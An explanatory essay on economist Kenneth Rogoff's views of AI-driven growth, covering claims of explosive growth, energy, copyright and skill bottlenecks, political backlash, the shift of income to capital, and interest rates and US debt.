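# Kenneth Rogoff on claims of explosive economic growth from AI

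## The claim of explosive growth and what Rogoff expects instead

Kenneth Rogoff is a Harvard economist and chess grandmaster who was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2001 to 2003. Since at least 2010, he has expected artificial intelligence (AI) to raise economic growth, but he doubts that the gains will come as quickly or as smoothly as many people who build AI predict. Some of them forecast growth at five times the rate of rich economies over the past century, and a few forecast much faster growth.

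The highest of these forecasts predict explosive growth in GDP, the market value of all goods and services an economy produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the present rate of roughly 3%. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 35 years at 2%, about 7 at 10% and under 3 at 30%.

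The case for such rates rests on a feedback loop. In an ordinary economy each new machine needs people to work with it, so adding machines alone raises output less and less. If AI can do the people's work too, these diminishing returns weaken. AI systems produce output, their owners spend part of it on more AI systems, and labour stops being scarce. Davidson adds a second loop through research, in which AI systems also come up with ideas that make everything else more productive. As a precedent, he points to world growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to reach 3%, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. AI could restore the loop. Davidson concluded that explosive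 growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

### What people in the industry forecast

Many AI insiders expect explosive growth well before 2100. The economists Moll and Imas collected some of their statements in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024) lists work at OpenAI and an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean a doubling every year, but his words would also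 fit two or three doublings over the decade, which would need growth of about 15 to 23% a year.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | Output per person in leading economies since 1900 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | Amodei, lower figure |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 times | Amodei, upper figure |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | Aschenbrenner; also Davidson's threshold |
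| 100% | 1 | about 33,000 times | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him |

Amodei's range falls well short of explosive growth as Davidson defines it, though it would still be extraordinary for a rich country. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that broadband lifted US growth by roughly a percentage point in the late 1990s, to around 5% a year. Growth of 15%, she says, would resemble China's over the quarter-century in which it went from an isolated farming society to a high-technology economy. Even at the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reach 15% by 2030 only in the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

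### From the chessboard to the productivity statistics

Rogoff came to AI through chess, which he once played professionally. He had watched IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs then improve far faster than the people learning from them. In *Grandmasters and Global Growth*, Rogoff (2010) drew on this to bet that the 2010s would be the decade in which AI "hits escape velocity" and starts to have an economic impact on a par with the emergence of India and China. In another chess column, Project Syndicate's *Artificial Intelligence and Globalization*, he wondered whether AI would change working life more than competition from those two countries would.

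Rogoff's Harvard colleague Alvin Roth was "a bit skeptical". In *Ken Rogoff on grandmasters and growth* (2010), Roth wrote that AI had been the next big thing for decades, and he pointed to expert systems, an earlier wave of AI that had also raised high hopes. Rogoff kept to his view, and in 2012 he debated Kasparov and others at Oxford. His opponents thought that invention had dried up and growth would stay slow, he later told the Oliver Wyman Forum in *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025). He again used chess in his reply, asking why AI would not do elsewhere what it had done so astoundingly there.

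By Rogoff's own account, growth in the 2010s fell well short of the bet. In *Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth*, Rogoff (2018) described the growth of the labour force, investment and productivity in the advanced economies over the previous 10 to 15 years as "dismally low". US productivity growth had fallen by roughly half since the technology boom of the mid-1990s. But AI had advanced as he expected. The same column opens with the "quantum leap" of a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess.

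That column, of 2 March 2018, is the closest he has come to a checkable forecast. Most economists at the time expected slow growth to last. The leading statement of their view was Robert J. Gordon's 2016 book, in which Gordon argued, in Rogoff's (2024) later summary, that inventions with a large economic effect were becoming scarcer and more marginal. Many scientists, especially younger ones, disagreed and thought that basic knowledge was advancing as fast as ever. Rogoff partly agreed with the scientists. He wrote that neither side had a great record of long-term prediction, and he called believers in a "singularity", the point at which machines invent better machines without human help, a "small but influential cult". But he thought it "quite plausible to expect a significant pickup in productivity growth" within five years.

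Rogoff described AI as "perhaps starting to gain traction", but it was only one of his reasons for expecting growth to pick up. The after-effects of the 2008 financial crisis were also fading, and he expected stronger growth to encourage firms to invest and adopt new technology, some of which would make up for a labour force that had almost stopped growing. He gave no figure for the pickup.

Brad DeLong, an economic historian, objected the same day. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he dismissed the AI of 2018 as a mixture of hype, pattern recognition and voice interfaces for databases, and predicted that none of it would show up in aggregate productivity statistics for at least a decade. He argued from history that leading firms apply a new technology a generation after it appears, and that the effect reaches the whole economy a generation after that. Taken literally, with 25 years to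 a generation, that is half a century from invention to statistics. Rogoff had already conceded part of this in his column, where he named railroads and electricity as technologies that businesses took a very long time to exploit, but he and DeLong disagreed about how long the delay would be this time.

The five years in Rogoff's prediction ended in March 2023. It is hard to say whether he was right, because he never said how large a "significant" pickup would be and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The direct test is to compare official US productivity growth, usually measured as growth in output per hour worked, over those five years with growth before 2018. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor 2026) offers indirect evidence. It reports that in 2023 the median participant in the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected US productivity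 to grow 1.3% a year over the next ten years. Forecasters who had just seen a strong pickup, and believed in it, would probably have named a higher number. But a forecast of the next decade doesn't measure the previous five years, so it leaves Rogoff's prediction more unconfirmed than refuted. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about three months before the five years ended, so the kind of AI now being debated can have had very little effect on productivity in that period.

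Since then the signs have moved in Rogoff's direction, though late. Kishor puts the forecasters' median at 1.8% in early 2026. *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the American Action Forum think tank, reports that US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and asks whether that was a lasting shift or another blip. The Federal Reserve called productivity growth "strong" in the summer of 2026, which prompted Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, to ask whether productivity was accelerating at all, a question that one very good quarter does not settle.

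DeLong's decade runs until 2028. What AI systems can now do has undermined his view of the technology, but his argument about diffusion does not depend on that view. The German development bank KfW (2026) suggests one reason, still conjectural, why the delay might be shorter than history implies. Earlier general-purpose technologies had to wait for complementary inventions such as the assembly line, whereas the computers, networks and data that AI needs already exist.

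### More confident about the destination than the date

Rogoff's later statements are broadly similar to the 2018 column, but they place less emphasis on an early pickup in growth and more on the obstacles to it. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Patel meant the automation, within 20 years, of every job that people can do purely through a computer. Rogoff did not dispute the premise. He replied that a big productivity boost is "fantastic" and that one that comes quickly "can solve problems", but he had reservations about the politics. That September he told the Oliver Wyman Forum that in the long run AI is "bigger than the printing press", but that in the short term its effect on jobs would be destabilising and would lead to policies that harm growth.

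In his October 2025 column *Will AI pay off the West's debts?*, Rogoff gave the most compact version of his position. He wrote that he had "long argued that AI will eventually solve the problem" of weak growth in advanced economies, and that he had also warned of obstacles, from electricity supply to intellectual property, that could slow the change. He did not say when "eventually" would be, although in 2018 he had been willing to talk about the next five years.

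In April 2026, in the Arab News column *Will AI solve wealthy countries’ debt woes?*, Rogoff allowed that the change "could come faster than anything we have dealt with before". He was writing about the displacement of office workers and whether they can adapt in time. He did not claim that output would rise as fast, and he expected AI to increase government deficits before reducing them.

His most hopeful piece is *Thriving in Today’s Age of Abundance* (Rogoff, 2026), published that spring. Although the title implies that abundance has already arrived, he argues only that Europe may turn out to be good at living with it "if AI lives up to its promise" and none of the catastrophes that sceptics fear happens. His reasons are Europe's long holidays, consumption taxes and habit of redistribution. In the meantime he expects Europe to be among the AI revolution's biggest losers, and he closes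 with a chess players' saying that before the endgame the gods have placed the middlegame.

### Capability, output and share prices

Rogoff made his most widely reported remark in a lecture at the Bank of Korea in Seoul on 12 November 2026. *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks* (Im, 2026) quotes him in English as predicting "a bursting of the AI bubble at some point". The Korean-language article *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고* (배, 2026) reports that he was 100% certain the AI boom would end in a huge collapse, though he did not know when.

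Rogoff's crash warning is a loose prediction about asset prices, not a verdict on AI or growth. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울 것…언제일진 몰라*, he added that the crash might come only after prices had tripled again. A year earlier, he had warned the Oliver Wyman Forum, "Don’t confuse the market with growth."

The October 2025 column explains why share prices could soar while GDP grows modestly. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and profits can rise because firms pay less for labour, without a matching rise in output. Share prices can also crash during a period of strong growth. In 2018 Rogoff cited 1995 to 2005 as a period of American dynamism that pessimists thought could not be repeated, and the dot-com crash of 2000 falls in the middle of it. A crash can hurt output for a while, and Rogoff expects this one to be very painful, above all for South Korea, which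 sells the chips. But a technology can continue to raise productivity after the investors who overpaid for it have lost money.

Rogoff's view of AI's capability is close to the industry's. He has been impressed by AI since Deep Blue, and he accepted Patel's definition of AGI without complaint. His doubts are about how capability turns into output. Musk, who had endorsed the forecast of doublings, also argues that AI will bring such abundance that inflation will no longer be a worry. Rogoff responded in Seoul that land will not become abundant and that AI will make minerals more expensive. According to 배, he also said that people's wants grow along with technology, so there is always something new to spend money on.

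Rogoff does not say how fast he expects an economy with advanced AI to grow in any of these columns, interviews and lectures, from 2010 to November 2026. In a report from Seoul, *로고프 "부채 늘려 부양, 더 깊은 침체 불러..AI거품 꺼지면 한국은 큰 고통*, 정 (2026) reports him as saying that if productivity grows by 1%, real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting inflation) rise as well. He was explaining why growth does not rescue a heavily indebted government, not forecasting 1% growth. "Meaningful but not explosive" is a fair summary of his tone, though not his wording, and his published views would fit growth of 3% or 6% a year.

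Rogoff has not called explosive growth impossible. In the October 2025 column, he applied the word "hyperbole" to the broader idea that AGI will solve all the rich world's problems after a long and painful transition, not to the growth forecasts. In the next sentence, which begins "Even if AGI supercharges growth", he asks who would get the money.

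## The material, legal and skill bottlenecks he cites

Rogoff's October 2025 column names four obstacles that could slow AI's effect on growth: electricity supply, intellectual-property rights, a lack of skilled AI workers, and the need for a framework, with "some kind of price mechanism", for how chatbots exchange information. He names all four in a single sentence, as examples from a longer list of "material, legal, economic, and social factors", and gives no size or date for any of them.

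Each is a possible bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and so limits output however cheap everything else becomes. The effect depends on how long the scarcity lasts. Suppose AI could raise an economy's growth from 2% to 10% a year, but a shortage delays this by five years. From then on the economy grows at 10%, but it stays about 31% smaller than it would have been without the delay. A shortage that never eases can keep the growth rate down permanently. Rogoff wrote only that the obstacles "could slow down the pace of this transformation", which sounds like a delay. A delay is enough to make a dated forecast wrong, such as Aschenbrenner's for the decade after 2024, but only a lasting limit would rule out explosive growth altogether.

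### Electricity

AI models run in data centres, so each round of the feedback loop behind the explosive forecasts, in which the output of AI systems pays for more AI systems, needs more electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. Data centres used under 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, when total consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

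The best evidence for Rogoff is that this projection has hardly changed since the IEA's 2025 report, even though investment has risen sharply. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. The IEA says the projection has hardly changed because of bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a slide deck for the IEA, places gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and two chip components on a timeline of roughly two to six years. Rogoff's list omits chips, but the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

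Some of the delay is regulatory. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for data centres (Department of Energy 2026). The largest, PJM, which covers the Mid-Atlantic, had missed its target for spare capacity as data-centre demand grew. In September it postponed an auction for backup power after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October FERC rejected most of PJM's proposal to curtail large users that do not bring matching new generation, partly because it intruded on the states' powers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms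 at FERC*). Two weeks later Miller objected, on behalf of corporate energy buyers, that this would slow connections for both (Miller 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*).

Transmission lines and power contracts are lacking, as well as power plants. Thomas (2026), writing for the power producers in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*, says that more than 55 gigawatts (GW) of generation had already cleared PJM's queue but needed transmission lines and contracts with data centres. The producers have an interest in making this claim. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

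The usual reply is that anything this profitable will attract the power it needs. Epoch AI points out that AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning, so AI companies could in principle outbid other users. They can also generate their own power. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of the data centres added each year to do so by 2028, with a total that could pass 40 GW. The IEA more cautiously forecasts 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, and calculates that a data centre relying on it must build 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Money also does little to overcome local opposition, which Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists alongside shortages of equipment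 and skilled labour. Martucci cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60% of data-centre capacity will come online as planned.

Still, the largest data centres keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A shortage of electricity also limits AI much less than it seems to, because each unit of electricity runs more computation every year. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that gain applied to all installed machines, which is a generous assumption, tripled electricity would run about 16 times as much computation (3 × 1.4⁵). Better software would accomplish more with the same electricity, although agents and video generators can use hundreds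 or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

Limited electricity supply will probably delay AI by a few years in places like the Mid-Atlantic, but not cap it near today's level. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once investment has relieved the bottlenecks. However, data centres now depend on outside lenders and investors, so the crash Rogoff predicts would also slow construction.

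At 30% growth a year, the whole economy would need more power, including the factories and robots. Ten years at that rate would multiply world output by nearly 14. The IEA expects world electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026, and ten years at that rate would multiply it by only 1.4. Unless power supply grew many times faster, each dollar of output would have to use about 90% less electricity than now. Some saving is likely, since the IEA expects AI to boost GDP mostly in knowledge-intensive services and to add only 1 to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. But its model covers task-by-task productivity gains, which are far from explosive growth. Electricity could prevent explosive growth while still leaving plenty of room for growth of 4 or 5%.

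### Intellectual property

Rogoff does not say which intellectual-property rights he has in mind. The obvious ones are copyrights in the text, images and code that developers use to train models. If developers must license this material, models will cost more. Investors may also invest less while it is unclear whether licenses are required.

In 2025 American trial courts gave mixed answers on whether AI training counts as fair use, the exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Their rulings don't bind other judges. In February Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a company had copied legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In June Judge William Alsup accepted it for training on books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but not for keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion,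 or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that unlicensed training would often be illegal if a model's output flooded the market for the originals.

The settlement, a rough guide to the cost, was very large for a copyright case but equal to less than 0.4% of what the biggest technology companies spent on capital that year. Licence fees move money from AI companies to authors and publishers without reducing output, unless they make a model too expensive to build. A court order to withdraw a model would do more damage, though developers in countries with looser rules could carry on. Copyright therefore looks like a fairly small obstacle to training, adding some cost and delay.

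Patents could matter more over time. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. If AI systems come to do most research, as in Davidson's second feedback loop, a company might be unable to patent much of what those systems discover. That would reduce the reward for research but let competitors copy the results sooner, so it could raise or lower growth overall.

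### Skilled workers

To reorganise its work around AI, a company needs people who understand both the work and the technology. If there are too few of them, capable models go unused. Rogoff's evidence of scarcity, however, concerns the laboratories that develop AI. *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?* (Rogoff, 2026) describes top programmers being offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These offers show how much rival laboratories value a few people, but they are weak evidence of a drag on the wider economy, because a programmer who moves from one firm to another adds little to the total.

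Stronger evidence comes from an IEA survey of energy companies, which found that a lack of digital skills was the largest single barrier to using more AI. Fragmented data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity were also barriers.

AI may remove this obstacle by doing the specialists' work. Rogoff's June column describes young engineers who fear that AI will automate white-collar work, "especially coding jobs". If AI is going to displace millions of programmers, a lack of programmers is unlikely to hold it back for long. He could reply that the shortage comes first and the displacement later, but that would again make the shortage a delay. Some skills look harder to replace, such as knowledge of how a particular firm runs, much of which nobody has written down, and the skills of people who build data centres and power lines, whose work software alone cannot do.

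### Prices for what chatbots tell each other

The fourth and least familiar obstacle is the lack of agreed rules for dealings between different companies' AI agents. Suppose that one company's agent plans a business trip and asks an airline's agent for seats, a hotel's for rooms and a newspaper's for reports on local strikes. The airline, hotel and newspaper each need to know whom the first agent represents, what it may see, what it owes, and who is liable if the answer is wrong. Without such rules, companies will block outside agents or make people check every exchange, and so lose much of the time the agents save.

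The price mechanism addresses a related problem, which is that information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy. If chatbots pass on a newspaper's reporting without paying for it, the newspaper has less reason to employ reporters, and chatbots eventually have less reporting to pass on. Rogoff expects AI companies to earn their money mostly through advertising, as social media companies did, but that would not guarantee a share for the people who supply the information. Lawsuits over past copying do not settle this part of the copyright problem.

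Pieces of such a framework existed before Rogoff's column. Anthropic published a standard for connecting models to outside data and tools in November 2024, Google followed with one for communication between agents in April 2025, and in July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access. The web grew quickly on a patchwork of standards, so growth may not require a "comprehensive framework". But AI standards could split along political lines. 김 reports that Rogoff said in Seoul that South Korea would have to keep a difficult balance between two rival camps of AI standards. Two camps would mean duplicated work and less trade, which would slow growth but not cap it. This obstacle is the hardest of the four to quantify, and Rogoff offers the least support for it.

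### Land, minerals and the reply to Musk

In his reply to Musk in November 2026, Rogoff also argued that some things, such as minerals and property in Seoul, will stay scarce however far AI advances. He was arguing against the idea that AI will end inflation, and 배 reports his conclusion that pressure on prices will remain. He also expects AI's own demand to add to that pressure. "There are many resources which AI will devour," Im quotes him as saying. Land near cities may be one of them. By Kauf's count, 19 of the 21 big AI data centres that companies are building in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

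This is incomplete as an argument about inflation. Inflation is a rise in the general price level, and that level can fall while flats in Seoul become more expensive, if enough other things become cheaper. Rogoff's examples do show that scarce things will become more expensive relative to the things AI makes plentiful.

He did not apply the argument to growth, but it has consequences there. Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each kind of good and service, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose AI makes most output grow by 30% a year while the supply of well-located housing and other fixed things does not grow. If people spend 20% of their money on the fixed things, the economy grows by 24%. But as everything else gets cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income bidding for the same flats. If the fixed things reach 80% of spending, the economy grows by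 only 6%, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

Spending may not shift that far, because builders can add floors and people who no longer commute can live further out. Minerals are less of a limit than land, because high prices pay for new mines, recycling and substitutes, though a mine takes years to open. Good locations are the only item Rogoff names that more investment and better AI cannot simply multiply.

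His other remark in Seoul, that people's wants grow with technology, instead helps the case for fast growth. If people wanted a fixed set of things, a rich enough society would stop buying more and growth would fade. Growing wants count against fast growth only if the new wants are for scarce things, such as a view of the Han River.

### Where the limits bind hardest

In his June 2026 column, Rogoff applies some of these limits to poorer countries. Hundreds of millions of Africans lack electricity, which he calls "the most basic prerequisite for AI infrastructure". Latin America saves little, and its history of debt crises deters foreign investors who might pay for data centres. Chile, Peru, Mexico and perhaps the Democratic Republic of the Congo could earn a lot from copper, cobalt and other minerals, but he warns that such wealth has often been a curse where institutions are too weak to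 spread it.

A country does not need its own data centres to use AI, since a firm in Lima can rent a model that runs in Virginia. That answers part of Rogoff's point about Latin America, but it does little for a village without power, and the profits and most of the tax revenue still go elsewhere. Rogoff worries mainly about the lost tax revenue, because without it a government cannot support people who lose their jobs.

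These gaps matter less for the growth forecasts than the harm they do to people suggests. Africa and Latin America together produce only about a tenth of world output at market exchange rates. If the rest of the world grew by 30% a year and these two regions did not grow, world output would still rise by about 27% in the first year.

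## Political backlash, the shift of income to capital, and interest rates

Most of Rogoff's October 2025 column is about politics, war and taxes. He expects AI to put many office workers out of work and governments to respond with policies that hold growth back. He also thinks that growth, even if it comes, will pay for less than optimists hope. He tends not to separate these two claims, but the second could be true without the first, since an economy can grow at 10% a year while its government struggles to pay its debts.

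### Displaced office workers

Rogoff expects the strongest resistance to AI to come from "hundreds of millions of displaced white-collar workers". He writes that they will become the next big political cause, as manufacturing workers are now and farm workers were in the 1960s and 1970s. He calls it "sheer fantasy" that a handful of firms could replace much of the workforce without massive upheaval. He thought Zohran Mamdani, the socialist who won the New York mayoral election a few weeks later, would be one politician to benefit.

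He had said much the same to Patel in June 2025. Patel asked whether AGI on his 20-year timetable would rescue America's public finances, and Rogoff answered that AGI arriving "that fast and that big" would "make the populism phenomenon we're facing now seem like nothing". Earlier in the interview he had compared workers displaced by AI to China's construction workers, who cannot easily move to other jobs now that the building boom is over.

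Rogoff models the political backlash he expects against AI on the one against globalisation. He told the Oliver Wyman Forum that globalisation had produced populists all over the world, and that AI would affect the labour force even more. The backlash against globalisation led to tariffs, which he considers bad for growth, but he is vaguer about what policies a backlash against AI would bring. In *Populists are fighting the wrong economic battle*, from December 2026, Rogoff (2026) rejected two popular remedies, punishing the rich and rolling back globalisation, because he thought neither would make work more rewarding.

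Rogoff's precedents support different conclusions about whether a political backlash would slow growth. Governments paid farmers large subsidies but did not ban the tractor, and output per farm worker kept rising. Manufacturing workers did get protection, but America's big tariff increases came in 2018 and 2025, long after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Giving office workers money, as governments did with farmers, would worsen public finances but let growth mostly continue, while laws that reserve work for people would slow it. A backlash as slow as the one against trade would come too late to stop a decade of explosive growth, though AI may displace people much faster than imports did.

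Compensating workers who lose their jobs would be expensive, but fast growth could cover the cost. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs and labour receives 60% of national income, replacing their entire wages would cost the government 12% of GDP. An economy growing at 10% a year adds that much output in a little over a year, while one growing at 3% takes nearly four years.

Rivalry between governments is another reason to doubt that a backlash would stop AI. Rogoff says that AI has contributed to an arms race between the United States and China, and a country that holds back risks falling behind. In his April 2026 Arab News column he called government regulation "virtually nonexistent", so resistance had not yet achieved much. But a government can race to build the best models and still forbid hospitals, courts and schools to replace their staff with AI. Such rules would hardly slow AI research,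 but they would slow growth a lot, because services like these make up much of a rich economy.

The backlash would probably be milder in Europe because of its welfare states, which Rogoff (2026) praises. He expects the United States to be at the forefront of both AI and the job losses, and he sees no reason to think that such a divided country will manage the transition well.

### Military AI

Many of the most advanced uses of AI are military, and Rogoff fears they will lead to an arms race and more wars, fought with drone armies. AI could also give small states and terrorist groups the equivalent of leading physicists and biologists. He writes that conflict and "geopolitical fracturing" harm long-term growth and are as likely to drain tax revenues as to boost them. By April 2026 he was warning that, without some international agreement, military AI could undo all the technology's benefits.

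Part of this fear comes from chess, where computers have shown that very aggressive moves people used to think unreasonable win games. Rogoff asked the Oliver Wyman Forum how soon every army would have a "hyperaggressive" AI general once AI generals kept beating human ones. Chess is a poor guide to war because one player's loss is the other's gain, while both sides can lose a war. A chess sacrifice also doesn't risk nuclear retaliation. His point about speed is stronger. If AI systems react faster than people can follow, a conflict could escalate before anyone has time to stop it.

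In Harvard Magazine's *‘Don’t Hold Your Breath’ for the Return of Low Interest Rates*, Rogoff said that the true cost of the war in Iran could be close to a trillion dollars, and that the closing of the Strait of Hormuz had cut off perhaps 20% of the world's oil supply. A trillion dollars is about 3% of America's yearly GDP, and the American economy would add that much in about four months if it were growing at 10% a year. A war would have to do far more damage to prevent explosive growth, for example by destroying the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips. That is possible, but Rogoff does not say how likely he thinks it is.

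An arms race without a war could even raise measured growth for a while, because GDP includes weapons and military research helped to create the computer and the internet. But it would leave less output for civilian use, and governments would borrow more.

### Profits, wages and tax revenue

A government has to collect the money to support displaced workers or buy drones. Rogoff thinks AI will almost certainly raise the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and lower the labour share. This shift lets stock prices soar while GDP grows modestly.

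Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, and AI lets firms cut their wage bill by a tenth while production barely rises. The government taxes wages at 25% and income from capital at 15%.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 102 | +2% |
| Wages | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Income from capital | 40 | 48 | +20% |
| Tax revenue | 21.0 | 20.7 | −1.4% |

If investors value shares at a fixed multiple of profits, and profits rise in line with income from capital, share prices also rise by 20%, ten times the increase in output. Tax revenue falls even though the economy has grown.

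The example depends on the lower tax rate for capital. Rogoff says governments find capital harder to tax because its owners tend to be few and politically powerful, and because they can move it across borders. He adds that higher tariff walls could keep capital at home but would ultimately be self-defeating.

Capital can still be taxed, and in this example a small increase in the rate, from 15% to 16.5%, would restore revenue to 21% of output. 吳 (2026), in *哈佛學者警告美債失控 美元霸權面臨多極化挑戰*, reports that Rogoff also proposed, in an interview with South Korea's *Chosun Daily*, that the United States consider a federal value-added tax. Such a tax applies to what people buy, so owners who have moved profits abroad still pay it when they spend them at home. It raises less revenue while owners reinvest their profits in more AI, as they do in the feedback loop behind the forecasts of explosive growth.

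The difficulty of taxing capital matters less the faster the economy grows. If AI multiplied output by ten and all of it went to capital, a 15% tax would still raise seven times the original revenue. The difficulty is a serious problem for a government hoping that growth of 3 or 4% will balance its budget, but it is not a reason to expect slow growth. The shift of income to capital may even speed up growth if the owners of capital invest more of that income than workers would have.

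Rogoff also worries that governments will spend whatever they collect. In the Arab News column, he points out that advanced economies are already rich enough to have managed their finances better, and that "being rich has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt".

### Interest rates and Bessent's plan

Rogoff told Patel that AI pushes real interest rates up for "lots of crude reasons". One is that AI needs a huge amount of energy, which requires investment. Another is that capital becomes more valuable when AI replaces workers, so firms want to invest even more. Patel suggested that people who expect to be richer might also spend more now, which would leave less saving to fund that investment.

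Rogoff says AI explains only part of the rise in real interest rates. The yield on ten-year inflation-indexed Treasury bonds, a common measure of the real interest rate, averaged about zero from 2012 to 2021 and had reached about 2% by September 2025. He considers the rise a return to normal. Rogoff (2024) blamed the earlier fall mainly on the 2008 financial crisis, and he expects government debt, rearmament and populism to keep rates high. The rise in rates is therefore weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

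Whether high interest rates slow growth depends on why they are high. If AI investments earn a lot, AI companies can afford to pay higher rates, which makes borrowing more expensive for home buyers and other firms. If rates are high because the government borrows too much, less money is left for private investment, and the Center for American Progress explains that productivity then grows more slowly over the long run.

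Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is less worried. When the US national debt reached $40 trillion in August 2026, he said the government "can grow our way out of that", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fiscal hawks skeptical of Bessent’s claim*. Rogoff replied later that month in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that fiddling with bond maturities won't save the US*. He wrote that Bessent was counting on AI-led growth to cut the deficit from about 6% of GDP to 3%. Rogoff agreed that this "could happen", but he expected AI profits to be much harder to tax than wages, and spending on pensioners, the military and populist demands to rise at least as fast as revenue.

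Rogoff added interest rates to the argument in an October interview, reported in Chinese in 东方财富网's *前IMF首席警告称：美国债务危机靠AI解决不了！* (2026). He said rates will keep rising if the wave of AI investment arrives. The government may collect more revenue, but with debt above 100% of GDP, each percentage-point rise in interest rates could cost it at least as much.

The usual formula for the debt ratio, government debt divided by GDP, makes it possible to check this:

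change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + deficit before interest

The interest rate is the average on all outstanding debt, and both it and the growth rate include inflation. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026) puts the debt at $32 trillion, roughly 100% of GDP, excluding what the government owes itself. According to 吳, interest on federal debt passed $1 trillion in 2026, so the average rate is a little over 3%. Interest is then about half of the 6% deficit, and the other 3% is the deficit before interest. The table assumes 4% growth at the start, half of it inflation.

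| At a debt ratio of 100% | Interest rate | Growth | Deficit before interest | Yearly change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, roughly | 3% | 4% | 3% | +2 points |
| Growth rises by a point | 3% | 5% | 3% | +1 point |
| Interest rises by a point too | 4% | 5% | 3% | +2 points |
| Spending also stays on its old path | 4% | 5% | 1.2% | +0.2 points |

In the third row the extra interest exactly cancels the extra growth, as Rogoff says. But this assumes that spending rises in line with GDP. Suppose federal revenue is 17% of GDP, spending before interest is 20%, and the boom makes GDP about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. If Congress kept spending on the path it would have followed without the boom, the deficit before interest would shrink from 3% to 1.2% of GDP. Bessent's plan could then come close to working, but Rogoff doubts that Congress would show such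 restraint.

Other estimates also depend heavily on spending. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation cites Fiscal Lab calculations that real growth of 2.7% a year would be enough if Congress immediately cut mandatory spending, such as Social Security, by 20%. The calculations predate a 2025 tax and spending law that added trillions to projected debt. The economist Kent Smetters estimates in Fortune (2026) that higher interest costs would offset about $750 billion of a $1.5 trillion gain from faster growth, or about half, which makes Smetters less pessimistic than Rogoff was in October.

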